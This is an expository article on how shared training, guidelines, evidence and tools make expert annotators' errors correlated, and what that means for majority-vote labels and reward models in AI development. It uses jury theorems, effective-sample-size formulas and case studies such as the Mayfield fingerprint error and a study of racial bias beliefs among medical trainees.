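# Correlated errors among experts who share training, tools or blind spots

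## What expert panels are for and what independent errors means

In AI development, an expert panel is a small group of specialists, typically three to five, who each label the same item, such as a scan, a proof, or a pair of answers from a language model. Developers combine the labels and treat the result as the truth, or as the closest approximation they can afford. This assumes that the experts err independently. If they do, three of them will seldom make the same mistake on the same item, so their agreement is good evidence. But experts who learned from the same textbook, follow the same guideline or consult the same AI system can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

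### From one label to a trained model

In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine a 20-kilogram child may take, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives the dose from a textbook edition that the publisher has since corrected, and answer B gives the corrected dose. Three paediatricians compare them. Two trained on the old edition and prefer A, and the third prefers B. Majority voting, the simplest form of aggregation, turns the three votes into one preference label, "A is better than B".

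The developer collects thousands of such labels and fits a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score $r$. The usual method treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds of a preference,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

and adjusts the scores until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. The dosage label therefore pushes $r(A)$ up and $r(B)$ down, and with them the scores of similar answers. Then a second model trains on the scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. No paediatrician need take part at this stage. If most labels on children's doses came from people who learned the old figure, the finished model will tend to give the old figure.

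Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe this path in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. They also note that some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, and that safety classifiers and benchmarks use human labels too.

Whether a wrong label does harm depends on how it is used. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both sets of labels ranked the six models identically. Jha attributes this largely to the small number of models, most of them far enough apart not to swap places, and estimates that the same change of annotators would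 displace at least one model in a ranking of ten with probability 0.86. Still, a ranking averages over many items, so some of the differences cancel. Reward models train on the labels item by item, and Jha conjectures, without testing it, that they inherit the differences. But a reward model generalises across similar items, so mistakes partly cancel there too if they are scattered, though not if they recur on one kind of item.

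### Why developers pay for experts, and why panels stay small

Most people cannot tell which dose of a drug is right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curates preference data for reward models, reports that people without domain expertise could not easily pick the better answer to some prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation such as medical advice, but adds that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to gather preferences in bulk.

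The obstacle is price. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, experts at Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI laboratories, average 111 dollars an hour, against 31 for the average AI trainer. Both figures come from Mercor, whose chief executive also claims that demand is three to four times what the company can supply. Top rates are higher, at up to 250 dollars for a dermatologist in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and 400 for a civil rights attorney in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. At 111 dollars an hour and five minutes an item, a panel of three costs about 28 dollars per item, or about 280,000 dollars for ten thousand items. Each extra expert adds over 90,000 dollars to that total.

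So panels stay small, and in many projects each annotator labels only part of the data. MultiPref has two experts per item, and Jha found that they disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule has to settle about half the corpus. Small panels can still have a large effect. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task.

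### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. He assumed that:

- the question has two possible answers, of which one is correct;
- every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than ½;
- whether one voter is right is independent of whether any other is;
- the majority decides.

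The probability of a correct majority then rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1. For three voters it is $3p^2-2p^3$. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time on a panel of three and 94.2% on a panel of five. All three members of the smaller panel are wrong together on only 0.8% of items.

The reason is easiest to follow by adding two voters to a panel of $2k+1$. The newcomers change the result only if the majority stood at a single vote and both of them vote against it. Counting the wrong majorities that they overturn, and subtracting the right ones, gives a net change of

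$$\binom{2k+1}{k}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{k+1}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor here is positive except possibly the last, which is negative when $p$ is below ½. In that case, adding voters makes the panel less accurate. Voters who are each right 40% of the time are right 35% of the time as a panel of three and 32% as a panel of five, so a single voter does best. Experts who are good overall can still be wrong more often than not about one kind of item, and on those items a larger panel of them does worse.

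AI developers have appealed to this tradition. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who did not filter annotators by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

### Conditional independence

Write $Y$ for the true label of an item and $L_1, L_2, L_3$ for the labels that three experts give it. The labels are conditionally independent if, for every true label $y$ and every combination of answers $a, b, c$,

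$$P(L_1{=}a,\,L_2{=}b,\,L_3{=}c \mid Y{=}y) = P(L_1{=}a \mid Y{=}y)\;P(L_2{=}b \mid Y{=}y)\;P(L_3{=}c \mid Y{=}y).$$

Experts' labels are conditionally independent if, once you know the true label, learning one expert's answer does not help you predict another's. Before anyone knows the true label, good experts' answers should be correlated, since they all track it. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) notes that majority voting implicitly assumes independent and equally reliable annotators. The Dawid-Skene model, a standard method for estimating each annotator's error rates, drops the assumption of equal reliability but keeps conditional independence.

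Conditioning on the truth also makes the competence requirement stricter, because each expert must be right more than half the time for each true label. Suppose three radiologists each read 95% of benign scans correctly but only 40% of malignant ones, and nine scans in ten are benign. Each is right on 89.5% of scans overall, but their majority vote is right on only 35% of malignant scans, compared with 40% for each radiologist alone.

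Keeping experts apart stops them from influencing one another, but their errors can still be dependent because they have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists these causes as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. If one expert errs, it is more likely that something they share was misleading on that item, and therefore that the others erred too. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) observe in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* that, in the extreme case, perfectly correlated jurors are statistically equivalent to one juror. The effective number of experts measures where a real panel falls between that extreme and full independence.

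### Four things that are easy to confuse

| What a panel can show | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Three radiologists all call a plainly broken wrist broken. |
| Error correlation | Two radiologists miss the same hairline fractures far more often than their separate miss rates would produce. |
| Bias of constant direction | One psychiatrist marks every answer half a point lower than a colleague does. |
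| Legitimate disagreement | Two psychiatrists differ on whether a chatbot must state that it is not a professional. |

Experts can agree often simply because they are usually right. If two experts each answer 95% of two-choice questions correctly, and their errors are fully independent, they agree on 90.5% of the questions. We therefore can't tell from a high agreement rate whether experts' errors are correlated. Finding out requires questions whose correct answers are known.

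A constant bias in one expert's ratings is comparatively harmless. It doesn't affect a correlation coefficient or a comparison between two answers, since a rater who marks both down equally still prefers the same one. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on five-point scales, and the most lenient averaged 4.19 against 3.64 for the strictest. Bias becomes a problem when several experts share it on a yes-or-no label. Suppose two radiologists each call 30% of benign scans malignant, never miss a malignant one, and see equal numbers of benign and malignant scans. Even if they err independently on the benign scans, over the whole set they err together twice as often as chance would predict, for an error correlation of 0.18. Computing the correlation separately for each true label removes this effect.

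Legitimate disagreement looks like error in the statistics. One of the three psychiatrists gave a high mark for "boundaries" only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers to which the more lenient of these two gave a 4, the other gave 163 a 2. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible. They chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different orientations, so the study shows that such disagreement exists but gives little idea how common it is. Where it exists, there is no correct label, so neither "error" nor "correlated errors" has a clear meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that jury theorems need a fact that makes one answer correct regardless of who votes.

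### Hard items and misleading items

Experts who share no school, guideline or tool can still have correlated errors, because some items are hard for everyone. For example, if nine items in ten are easy, with a 5% chance of error for each expert, and one in ten is so hard that every expert is guessing between two labels, each expert errs on 9.5% of items overall. Two such experts err together on 2.7% of items, compared with 0.9% if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of 0.21. Their errors are independent within the hard items alone, but across all items they are correlated because an error by one expert makes it more likely that the item is hard.

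Sorting items finely enough to make errors independent within each group may not be enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the finer the sorting, the more likely it is that some groups will contain misleading items, on which experts are wrong more often than right. Enlarging the panel does not help with those items. Even if experts are right more often than wrong overall, a very large panel is right only on the items where circumstances favour the truth, plus half of those where they favour neither answer.

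Hard items and misleading items look different to someone auditing a panel. When three experts are guessing between two labels on a hard item, their votes split three times in four, which alerts the auditor that the item may be hard. When something the experts share makes each of them wrong with probability 0.9, all three agree on the wrong label 73% of the time, and the item looks easy from the votes alone.

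### Three common causes

Schooling is the cause at work in the dosage example: experts who learned the same outdated figure will repeat it without ever meeting.

Written guidelines work in a similar way, and developers introduce them on purpose. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, describes domain experts as an "expensive, low-throughput resource" and recommends raising agreement between them without buying more of their time. Project leads screen the draft guideline for gaps, then calibrate the experts on it. This clears up real misunderstandings, but where the guideline is wrong, everyone who follows it will be wrong on the same items, and measured agreement will still improve.

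AI assistance is the newest of the three, and panel organisers may not know that experts are using it. Mint reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, in part to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a company spokeswoman said some had done so. Experts who ask the same system about the same item may all adopt the same wrong answer.

None of these causes guarantees that experts will give the same labels, let alone make the same errors. The three psychiatrists had similar professional training, used the same rubric and had a 90-minute calibration session, but the reliability of a single rater was still between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

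## Estimating how many independent opinions a panel is worth

A panel of five experts is worth five independent opinions if their errors are independent, but only one if they always err on the same items. For panels in between, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a formula for calculating the effective number of experts from the correlation between their errors.

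### The Clemen-Winkler formula

Suppose $J$ experts each estimate the same unknown number, such as the width of a tumour in millimetres. Each estimate is the true width plus an error. The errors average zero, all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The model also assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which Clemen and Winkler (1986) defend by arguing that a forecast error has many separate sources.

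Because the experts are interchangeable, the best way to combine them is a plain average. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, so the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Bigl(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\,r\sigma^2\Bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl(1+(J-1)r\bigr).$$

If $n$ experts erred independently, the error of their average would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

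$$n = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)r} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/J}.$$

In the second form, $(1-r)/J$ shrinks toward zero as the panel grows while $r$ stays fixed, so $n$ approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. When $r$ is positive, one can think of each error as a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$ plus a private part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging makes the private parts cancel but does not reduce the shared part, which is the same in every estimate.

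| Experts on the panel | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Clemen and Winkler call upper bounds of this kind "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.3, going from five experts to ten buys less than half of one independent expert. At the prices worked out earlier, those five extra people cost about 460,000 dollars over ten thousand items. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe it as the formula's surprising answer that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little. (Someone who lowers the panel's average correlation contributes more, which is the idea behind Robin Hogarth's rule for choosing the next expert.)

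The $r$ in this formula must be the correlation between errors. It's easy to use the correlation between opinions by mistake, because people can compute that without knowing the truth. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect correlations between experts' opinions of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But those figures include the agreement that comes from being right. Suppose the variance of tumours' true widths is four times the variance of each radiologist's errors, and the errors are independent. The radiologists' estimates then correlate at 0.8. Someone who put 0.8 into the formula would conclude that five radiologists are worth 1.2 independent opinions, when they are worth five.

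### The trap example

Most expert labels are choices between two options, so this example uses votes instead of measurements. On 10% of the items, the traps, a common cause such as an outdated textbook makes every expert wrong. On the other 90%, the experts err independently, and each is right 8 times in 9. Each expert is therefore right on 80% of all items, since $0.9 \times 8/9 = 0.8$. Later sections call this the trap example.

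Two of these experts err together on every trap and on a few other items:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 = 0.111.$$

If the two experts, who each err on a fraction 0.2 of the items, made independent errors, they would err together on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ of the items. The observed fraction is 0.071 higher. The largest possible excess, for two experts who always err together, is $0.2 - 0.04 = 0.16$. The error correlation is therefore $0.071 / 0.16 = 0.44$.

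A majority of five is always wrong on the traps and right on 98.8% of the other items, so its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.988 = 89.0\%$, compared with 94.2% when errors were independent. Adding experts can raise accuracy on the other items toward 100%, but the majority will still get every trap wrong, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

| Experts | Majority right, trap example | Majority right, independent errors | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, trap example | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, independent errors |
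|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 65 |
| 5 | 89.0% | 94.2% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,025 |
| 9 | 89.9% | 98.0% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 262,145 |

The loss in accuracy is modest, about five percentage points for a panel of five, but the reliability of a unanimous verdict falls far more. Five experts all choose the right label on $0.9 \times (8/9)^5 = 49.9\%$ of the items and all choose the wrong one on 10.0%, nearly all of them traps. About one unanimous verdict in six is therefore wrong. An auditor who assumed independence would expect about one in a thousand to be wrong, underestimating the error rate by a factor of about 170.

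Unanimity also becomes less trustworthy as the panel grows. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake on an ordinary item, so correct unanimous verdicts become rarer, while panels of any size are unanimously wrong on every trap. In this example, a unanimous verdict from nineteen or more experts is more likely to be wrong than right.

By the same arithmetic, a split vote is more reliable than a unanimous one, because a single correct vote rules out a trap. On a panel of five, a 4–1 verdict is right 99.8% of the time and a 3–2 verdict 88.9%, compared with 83.3% for a 5–0 verdict. In this example, a project that reviews split votes and accepts unanimous ones would be reviewing its more reliable labels.

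Some of these results assume that a trap catches every expert. If each expert had a one-in-ten chance of escaping each trap, with overall accuracy still at 80%, about one in nine unanimous verdicts from a panel of five would be wrong. A 4–1 verdict would be only slightly safer than a 5–0 verdict, and a 3–2 verdict would be the least reliable of the three. Unanimous verdicts would still be risky, but the ranking of verdicts by reliability would change.

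### Why one correlation figure cannot describe every panel

For the trap panel of five, the Clemen-Winkler formula gives an effective number of $5/(1+4\times 0.444) = 1.8$ independent experts. The panel's majority vote, though, is right almost as often as that of three independent experts (89.0% against 89.6%). But all five members are wrong together more often than two independent experts, who would both be wrong on 4% of items.

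These answers differ because the formula describes the variance of the share of experts who err on an item, which it gives correctly for two-choice labels. The majority is wrong when more than half the experts err, and an error is unanimous when all of them do. Two panels can have the same variance but very different chances of a wrong majority or a unanimous error.

In a second invented panel, 36% of the items are confusing but not hopeless. Each expert errs on these with probability 5/9, independently of the others, and nobody errs on the remaining 64%. As in the trap panel, each expert is right 80% of the time, any two experts err together on 11.1% of the items, and the error correlation is 0.44.

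| Panel of five | Trap items | Confusing items |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert right | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective number by the formula | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All five wrong | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1 in 6 | 1 in 35 |
| Majority right | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| Majority right, very large panel | 90% | 64% |

The second panel makes far fewer unanimous errors than the trap panel, but its majority is less accurate, even less accurate than a single member. Its experts are wrong slightly more often than right on the confusing items, so adding members makes the majority worse, whereas it helps the trap panel a little. Members of both panels are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.44, so those two figures alone can't distinguish the panels.

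*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure how wide a gap these two figures leave open. Weak supervision means training on labels from many cheap, error-prone sources. The method lists every possible pattern of right and wrong labels, requires the patterns' probabilities to match each labeller's known accuracy and each pair's known rate of agreement, and searches for the probabilities that make the majority wrong most often. The search is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly for small panels.

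For three experts, the possible range of majority accuracy can be calculated by hand, because once the individual accuracies and pairwise agreements are fixed, only the chance that all three err together can vary. If each expert is right 80% of the time and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.44, that chance can be anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1%. The majority is then right on between 71.1% and 88.9% of the items. Its accuracy is lowest when the experts mostly err in pairs, because two wrong votes out of three make a majority. It is highest when they err either all together or one at a time.

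A single figure between those limits requires an extra assumption. Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula for the accuracy of a majority uses one pairwise correlation, $r$, and sets all correlations among three or more jurors to zero, which they describe as a modelling assumption and not a statement of ignorance. For three experts who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives the majority a probability of $0.896 - 0.288r$ of being right. Once $r$ passes one third, the majority is right less often than a single member. At 0.44 it is right 76.8% of the time, ten points below the trap panel of three. For five experts with the same accuracy, the model allows no correlation above 0.40, so it cannot represent the trap panel.

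A majority vote can be less reliable than independent votes would be even when the pairwise correlation between experts' errors is zero. Lundberg's *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions* gives an extreme case with three people who are each right half the time. Either all three are right or exactly one is, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. Any two of them err independently, but their majority is right only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for three people tossing separate coins. Anyone who knew the pattern could still identify the true option with certainty, because it always receives an odd number of votes. No real panel is likely to behave like this, but the example shows that checking experts two at a time can miss dependence that affects the vote.

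### What any rule can guarantee when the dependence is unknown

Suppose a panel's organiser knows how accurate each expert is but nothing about how their errors are related. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) look for the rule with the highest average payoff under the least favourable dependence. For a question with two possible truths and two possible actions, the answer is to follow the best single expert and ignore the rest. All other rules guarantee a lower average payoff if one expert is strictly best and every signal can occur under either truth.

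In one medical example, patients have either Covid or flu, with equal probability. A treatment has a value of 30 for a patient with Covid and -20 for one with flu. One study reports that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another reports fever in 50% of Covid patients and 10% of flu patients. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

Treating everyone who coughs yields $\tfrac12(0.9 \times 30 - 0.5 \times 20) = 8.5$ per patient, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. If the symptoms are independent within each disease, treating anyone who has either symptom yields 8.75, which is 0.25 more than treating on cough alone. But if Covid patients with a fever always cough as well, while flu patients with a fever never do, including fever adds no Covid patients and an additional tenth of the flu patients. The yield then falls to 7.5, which is 1 less than treating on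 cough alone.

The general proof uses two rates, the proportion of Covid patients treated and the proportion of flu patients treated. Under the least favourable dependence between sources, every pair of rates achievable with all the sources together is a mixture of pairs achievable with single sources. The payoff is a weighted sum of the two rates, so a mixture can't have a higher payoff than the best pair in it.

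If five radiologists are each right 80% of the time on both benign and malignant scans, but we don't know how their errors are correlated, no method of combining their labels can guarantee more than 80% accuracy. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) considers two experts who also predict each other's answers. When the correlation between the experts is unrestricted, neither these predictions nor a randomised rule reduces the worst-case shortfall relative to a fully informed decision-maker.

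The result does not support always using one expert, because with more than two actions, different sources can be best for different parts of the decision. When de Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, one that helps flu patients, using cough to decide on the first and fever to decide on the second guarantees 17, against 15 for either symptom alone. With two possible truths, a rule can also follow a recommendation that all sources share without lowering its guarantee. In the trap example, a unanimous five are still right five times in six, so overruling them would be a mistake, as would recording their label as near-certain.

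Lundberg reaches a similar conclusion about majority votes by constructing a sequence of experts, each informative and no two identical, for whom the majority vote of any odd-sized panel is right exactly as often as a single member. In that construction, every split vote is equally likely whichever answer is true, so only a unanimous vote carries information.

Adding experts can also make a panel less accurate, because weaker experts who err together can outvote a better one. For example, a panel might have one expert who is right 80% of the time and two who are each right 75% of the time. If all three err independently, their majority is right 86% of the time. If the weaker two always give the same label, they decide every vote, and the panel is right 75% of the time.

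A group does better if it knows how its members' votes depend on one another and reasons correctly from that knowledge. Lundberg proves that, when the pattern of votes is symmetric between the two possible truths, such a group favours the wrong option no more often than its best member would. If one member is right 90% of the time, the group favours the wrong option on at most 10% of questions, whatever its size, and is undecided on at most 20%. Few organisers know the dependence, so Lundberg advises a cautious authority to delegate important decisions to experts instead of enlarging the group. One difficulty for a labelling project is that finding the best expert requires items whose true labels are known, though the same items would also reveal something about the dependence.

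### The reply that correlated panels still beat one expert

A good deal of evidence weighs against worrying too much about the worst case. Clemen (1989) reviews some twenty years of work on combining forecasts and calls the results "virtually unanimous" that combination improves accuracy, for human judgment as well as statistical models. In the studies that Broomell and Budescu cite, accuracy rises with every added adviser, though each addition helps less as the correlation grows. The formula also gives an $n$ above 1 for any panel whose errors are less than perfectly correlated. In the trap example, five experts beat one by nine points.

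The worst-case result doesn't contradict any of this. It concerns what an organiser can guarantee before learning anything about how the experts' errors are related, and no one arranges real experts' errors to do the most damage. An organiser with no reason to suspect a misleading common cause should expect a panel to do better than one of its members picked at random, so the worst-case result alone is not a good reason to replace a panel with a single expert.

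But most of the evidence concerns averages of numerical estimates. The squared error of an average can never exceed the average of the members' squared errors, however the errors are related. Estimates on opposite sides of the truth cancel, and if all fall on the same side, the average is still no worse than the typical member. A majority vote between two choices can be less accurate than the typical member. The panel with the confusing items was right 78.3% of the time, although each member was right 80% of the time. So the forecasting record supports averaging experts' probabilities or measurements more strongly than it supports majority votes.

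Panels that confer also risk drifting into consensus. Kaniovski and Zaigraev model this drift in jurors who also become more competent with practice. In their baseline case, juries of three and five end up less accurate than a single person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. These results depend on the model's chosen parameters, and experts who label separately would not build consensus in the same way. The results are still a concern for the usual panel of three to five if its members discuss items as they go.

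Voting also changes the mix of errors. In the trap example, half of a single expert's mistakes are on traps and the other half are scattered among ordinary items. A majority vote of five experts lowers the error rate from 20% to 11.0%, but 91% of the remaining errors are on traps. The vote removes most of the scattered errors but none of the trap errors, which do more harm to a reward model.

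## Finding what experts share: schooling, evidence and written guidelines

Since voting does little against shared errors, anyone running a panel needs a list of what its members have in common, preferably before they label anything. Broomell and Budescu's 2009 model helps to organise such a list. It explains the correlation between two experts' opinions by the information they use and how much importance each gives it.

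### The Broomell-Budescu model

A cue, in this model, is any piece of information that bears on the answer, such as the size of a nodule on a lung scan. An expert's opinion is a weighted sum of $N$ cues plus noise:

$$x = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Nc_N + e.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. All experts have access to all the cues. The noise $e$ stands for one expert's own misreadings and slips. Five quantities determine how closely two experts' opinions correlate:

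- $\rho_c$, the correlation between cues, which is high if large nodules also tend to have ragged edges;
- $N$, the number of cues;
- $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of an expert's weights, which is zero for someone who weights all cues equally and largest for someone who relies on one;
- $\rho_w$, the correlation between the two experts' weights, which is 1 if they have the same priorities;
- $\delta$, the variance of an expert's noise divided by the variance of the weighted sum of cues.

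Suppose all cues have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, and the two experts are alike in their noise and in how unevenly they weight the cues. The correlation between their opinions is then

$$\frac{\rho_c+(1-\rho_c)A}{\rho_c+(1-\rho_c)B}\times\frac{1}{1+\delta},$$

where $A = \tfrac1N+(N-1)\rho_w\sigma_w^2$ and $B = \tfrac1N+(N-1)\sigma_w^2$. $A$ is also what you get by multiplying the two experts' weights on each cue and adding up the products, and $B$ is the sum of one expert's squared weights.

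For example, two radiologists rate how suspicious a nodule is from its size and the raggedness of its edge, with $\delta = 1/9$. The first gives size a weight of 0.8 and the edge 0.2, so $B = 0.64+0.04 = 0.68$. If the second uses the same weights, $A$ is also 0.68 and their opinions correlate at 0.90, however strongly the two cues are correlated. If the second reverses the weights, $A = 0.16+0.16 = 0.32$, and with uncorrelated cues their opinions correlate at $0.32/0.68 \times 0.9 = 0.42$.

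| Correlation between size and edge | Same weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In the model, schooling affects the weights, because people who trained together learn to look for the same things. Shared data affects the cues, because measurements from the same scan or hospital records tend to move together. When they do, hiring radiologists from rival schools does little to make their opinions more independent. At a cue correlation of 0.8, even opposite priorities lower the correlation between opinions only from 0.90 to 0.83.

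Broomell and Budescu compared how quickly the correlation between opinions changes as each quantity changes. The correlation between cues had the largest effect over most of the plausible range, and the difference between its effect and the others grew as they added cues. They also report that adding cues raises the correlation between opinions. That can happen when experts spread their weights more thinly over a longer list, but if the variance of the weights stays fixed, the formula gives a lower correlation.

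They tested the model on 16 self-described experts from fantasy baseball leagues, who valued players from statistics with the names removed. Each of four groups saw a different set of statistics, or cues. Opinions correlated at 0.61 on average in the group whose cues were least correlated (0.27) and at 0.88 in the group whose cues were most correlated (0.74). The model predicted 0.60 and 0.92, and put all four groups in the right order. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the predictions used weights and noise levels estimated from the same people's judgments. Cue correlation alone didn't determine the order, since a group with five cues correlated at 0.61 agreed less than a group with four cues correlated at 0.49.

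### From correlated opinions to correlated errors

All these correlations are between opinions, but the same formula can describe errors if each cue equals the truth plus an error of its own. Since the weights add up to 1, subtracting the truth from an expert's opinion leaves the weighted sum of the cues' errors plus noise. The formula then gives the correlation between experts' errors, with $\rho_c$ as the correlation between the cues' errors and $\delta$ as the noise relative to their weighted sum. A blurred scan that makes a nodule look both larger and more ragged raises $\rho_c$. Two radiologists with identical weights will err together even if the cues' errors are unrelated, since both rely on the same faulty measurements to the same degree.

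Published correlations need a correction before anyone uses them this way. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. If each forecaster's opinions correlate at $v$ with the true values and at $r$ with another forecaster's, the correlation that remains once the true value is held fixed is

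$$\frac{r-v^2}{1-v^2}.$$

With $r=0.60$ and a hypothetical $v$ of 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.22. By the Clemen-Winkler formula, the thirteen would then be equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters, compared with 1.6 if the uncorrected 0.60 were used. The correlations for medicine quoted earlier need the same correction. Correction doesn't always remove the problem, though, since the published figures for the baseball experts imply a remaining correlation between 0.5 and 0.6.

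The model treats experts as unbiased, so it leaves out any false rule that they all learned and that shifts their answers on one kind of item. This omission matters for labelling. To find such rules, we have to look at cases where several experts were wrong in the same way. Some of these cases establish a common cause, but others show only that the experts made the same error, for reasons that remain open.

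### Shared evidence: four examiners and one fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag, and an FBI examiner ran it through a database that returns the closest candidates. He matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and their unit chief confirmed the match, as did a court-appointed expert after Mayfield's arrest. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the FBI accepted that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whom Spanish police had identified.

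*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) traced the error with the help of three outside fingerprint experts. They had the true source's prints, so they could check every feature that the FBI had relied on. Up to ten features of the print lay in similar positions on Mayfield's finger and the true source's. The court-appointed expert said he had never seen or read of prints from two people sharing even eight.

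The FBI found Mayfield by searching a huge database for the closest candidates, which made such a coincidence more likely because this kind of search also finds the non-matches most likely to mislead an examiner. A former member of a certification board told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. That count is only suggestive unless we also know how many correct identifications began with a computer search.

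Shared evidence was a common cause in this case, since four experienced people compared the same two misleading prints. It is less clear whether they also influenced one another. The unit chief admitted that his regard for his two colleagues had biased his review. The verifier declined to be interviewed, and the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that knowing the first result had swayed him. But a panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought the later examinations were "tainted" by that knowledge.

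The Inspector General gave weight to the court-appointed expert's agreement because the expert faced no pressure from FBI colleagues. But the expert later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew what the FBI had concluded, which could have influenced him.

A labelling project should record how each item reached the panel as well as who labelled it. If a search selected the items because they resemble correct ones, misleading items will be more common than in a random sample.

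### Shared beliefs: what medical trainees hold in common

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked 222 white American medical students and residents to rate statements about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven were false, such as the statement that Black people's skin is thicker. About half the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's in two mock cases, and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient.

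It would be easy to blame medical school, but the pattern across groups points elsewhere.

| Group | Average share of false statements accepted | Accepted "thicker skin" |
|---|---|---|
| White adults without medical training | 22% | 58% |
| First-year students | 15% | 40% |
| Second-year students | 16% | 42% |
| Third-year students | 5% | 22% |
| Residents | 7% | 25% |

The trainees accepted fewer of these statements than lay people did, and the more advanced groups accepted the fewest. The study surveyed different people at one time, so it can't show that training removed the beliefs, but nothing in it suggests that training caused them. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assume that Black people feel less pain, which suggests a source in the wider culture.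 *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* argues that teaching materials may sustain the beliefs, but doesn't test this.

Responses to the statement that Black people have denser, stronger bones are better evidence of the effect of schooling. Hoffman and colleagues didn't count it among their false statements because research on it is mixed. Only 25% of first-year students accepted it, compared with 78% of second-years, 41% of third-years and 29% of residents. A jump that large in one year group looks like the effect of a course, although the study didn't examine what the students had been taught.

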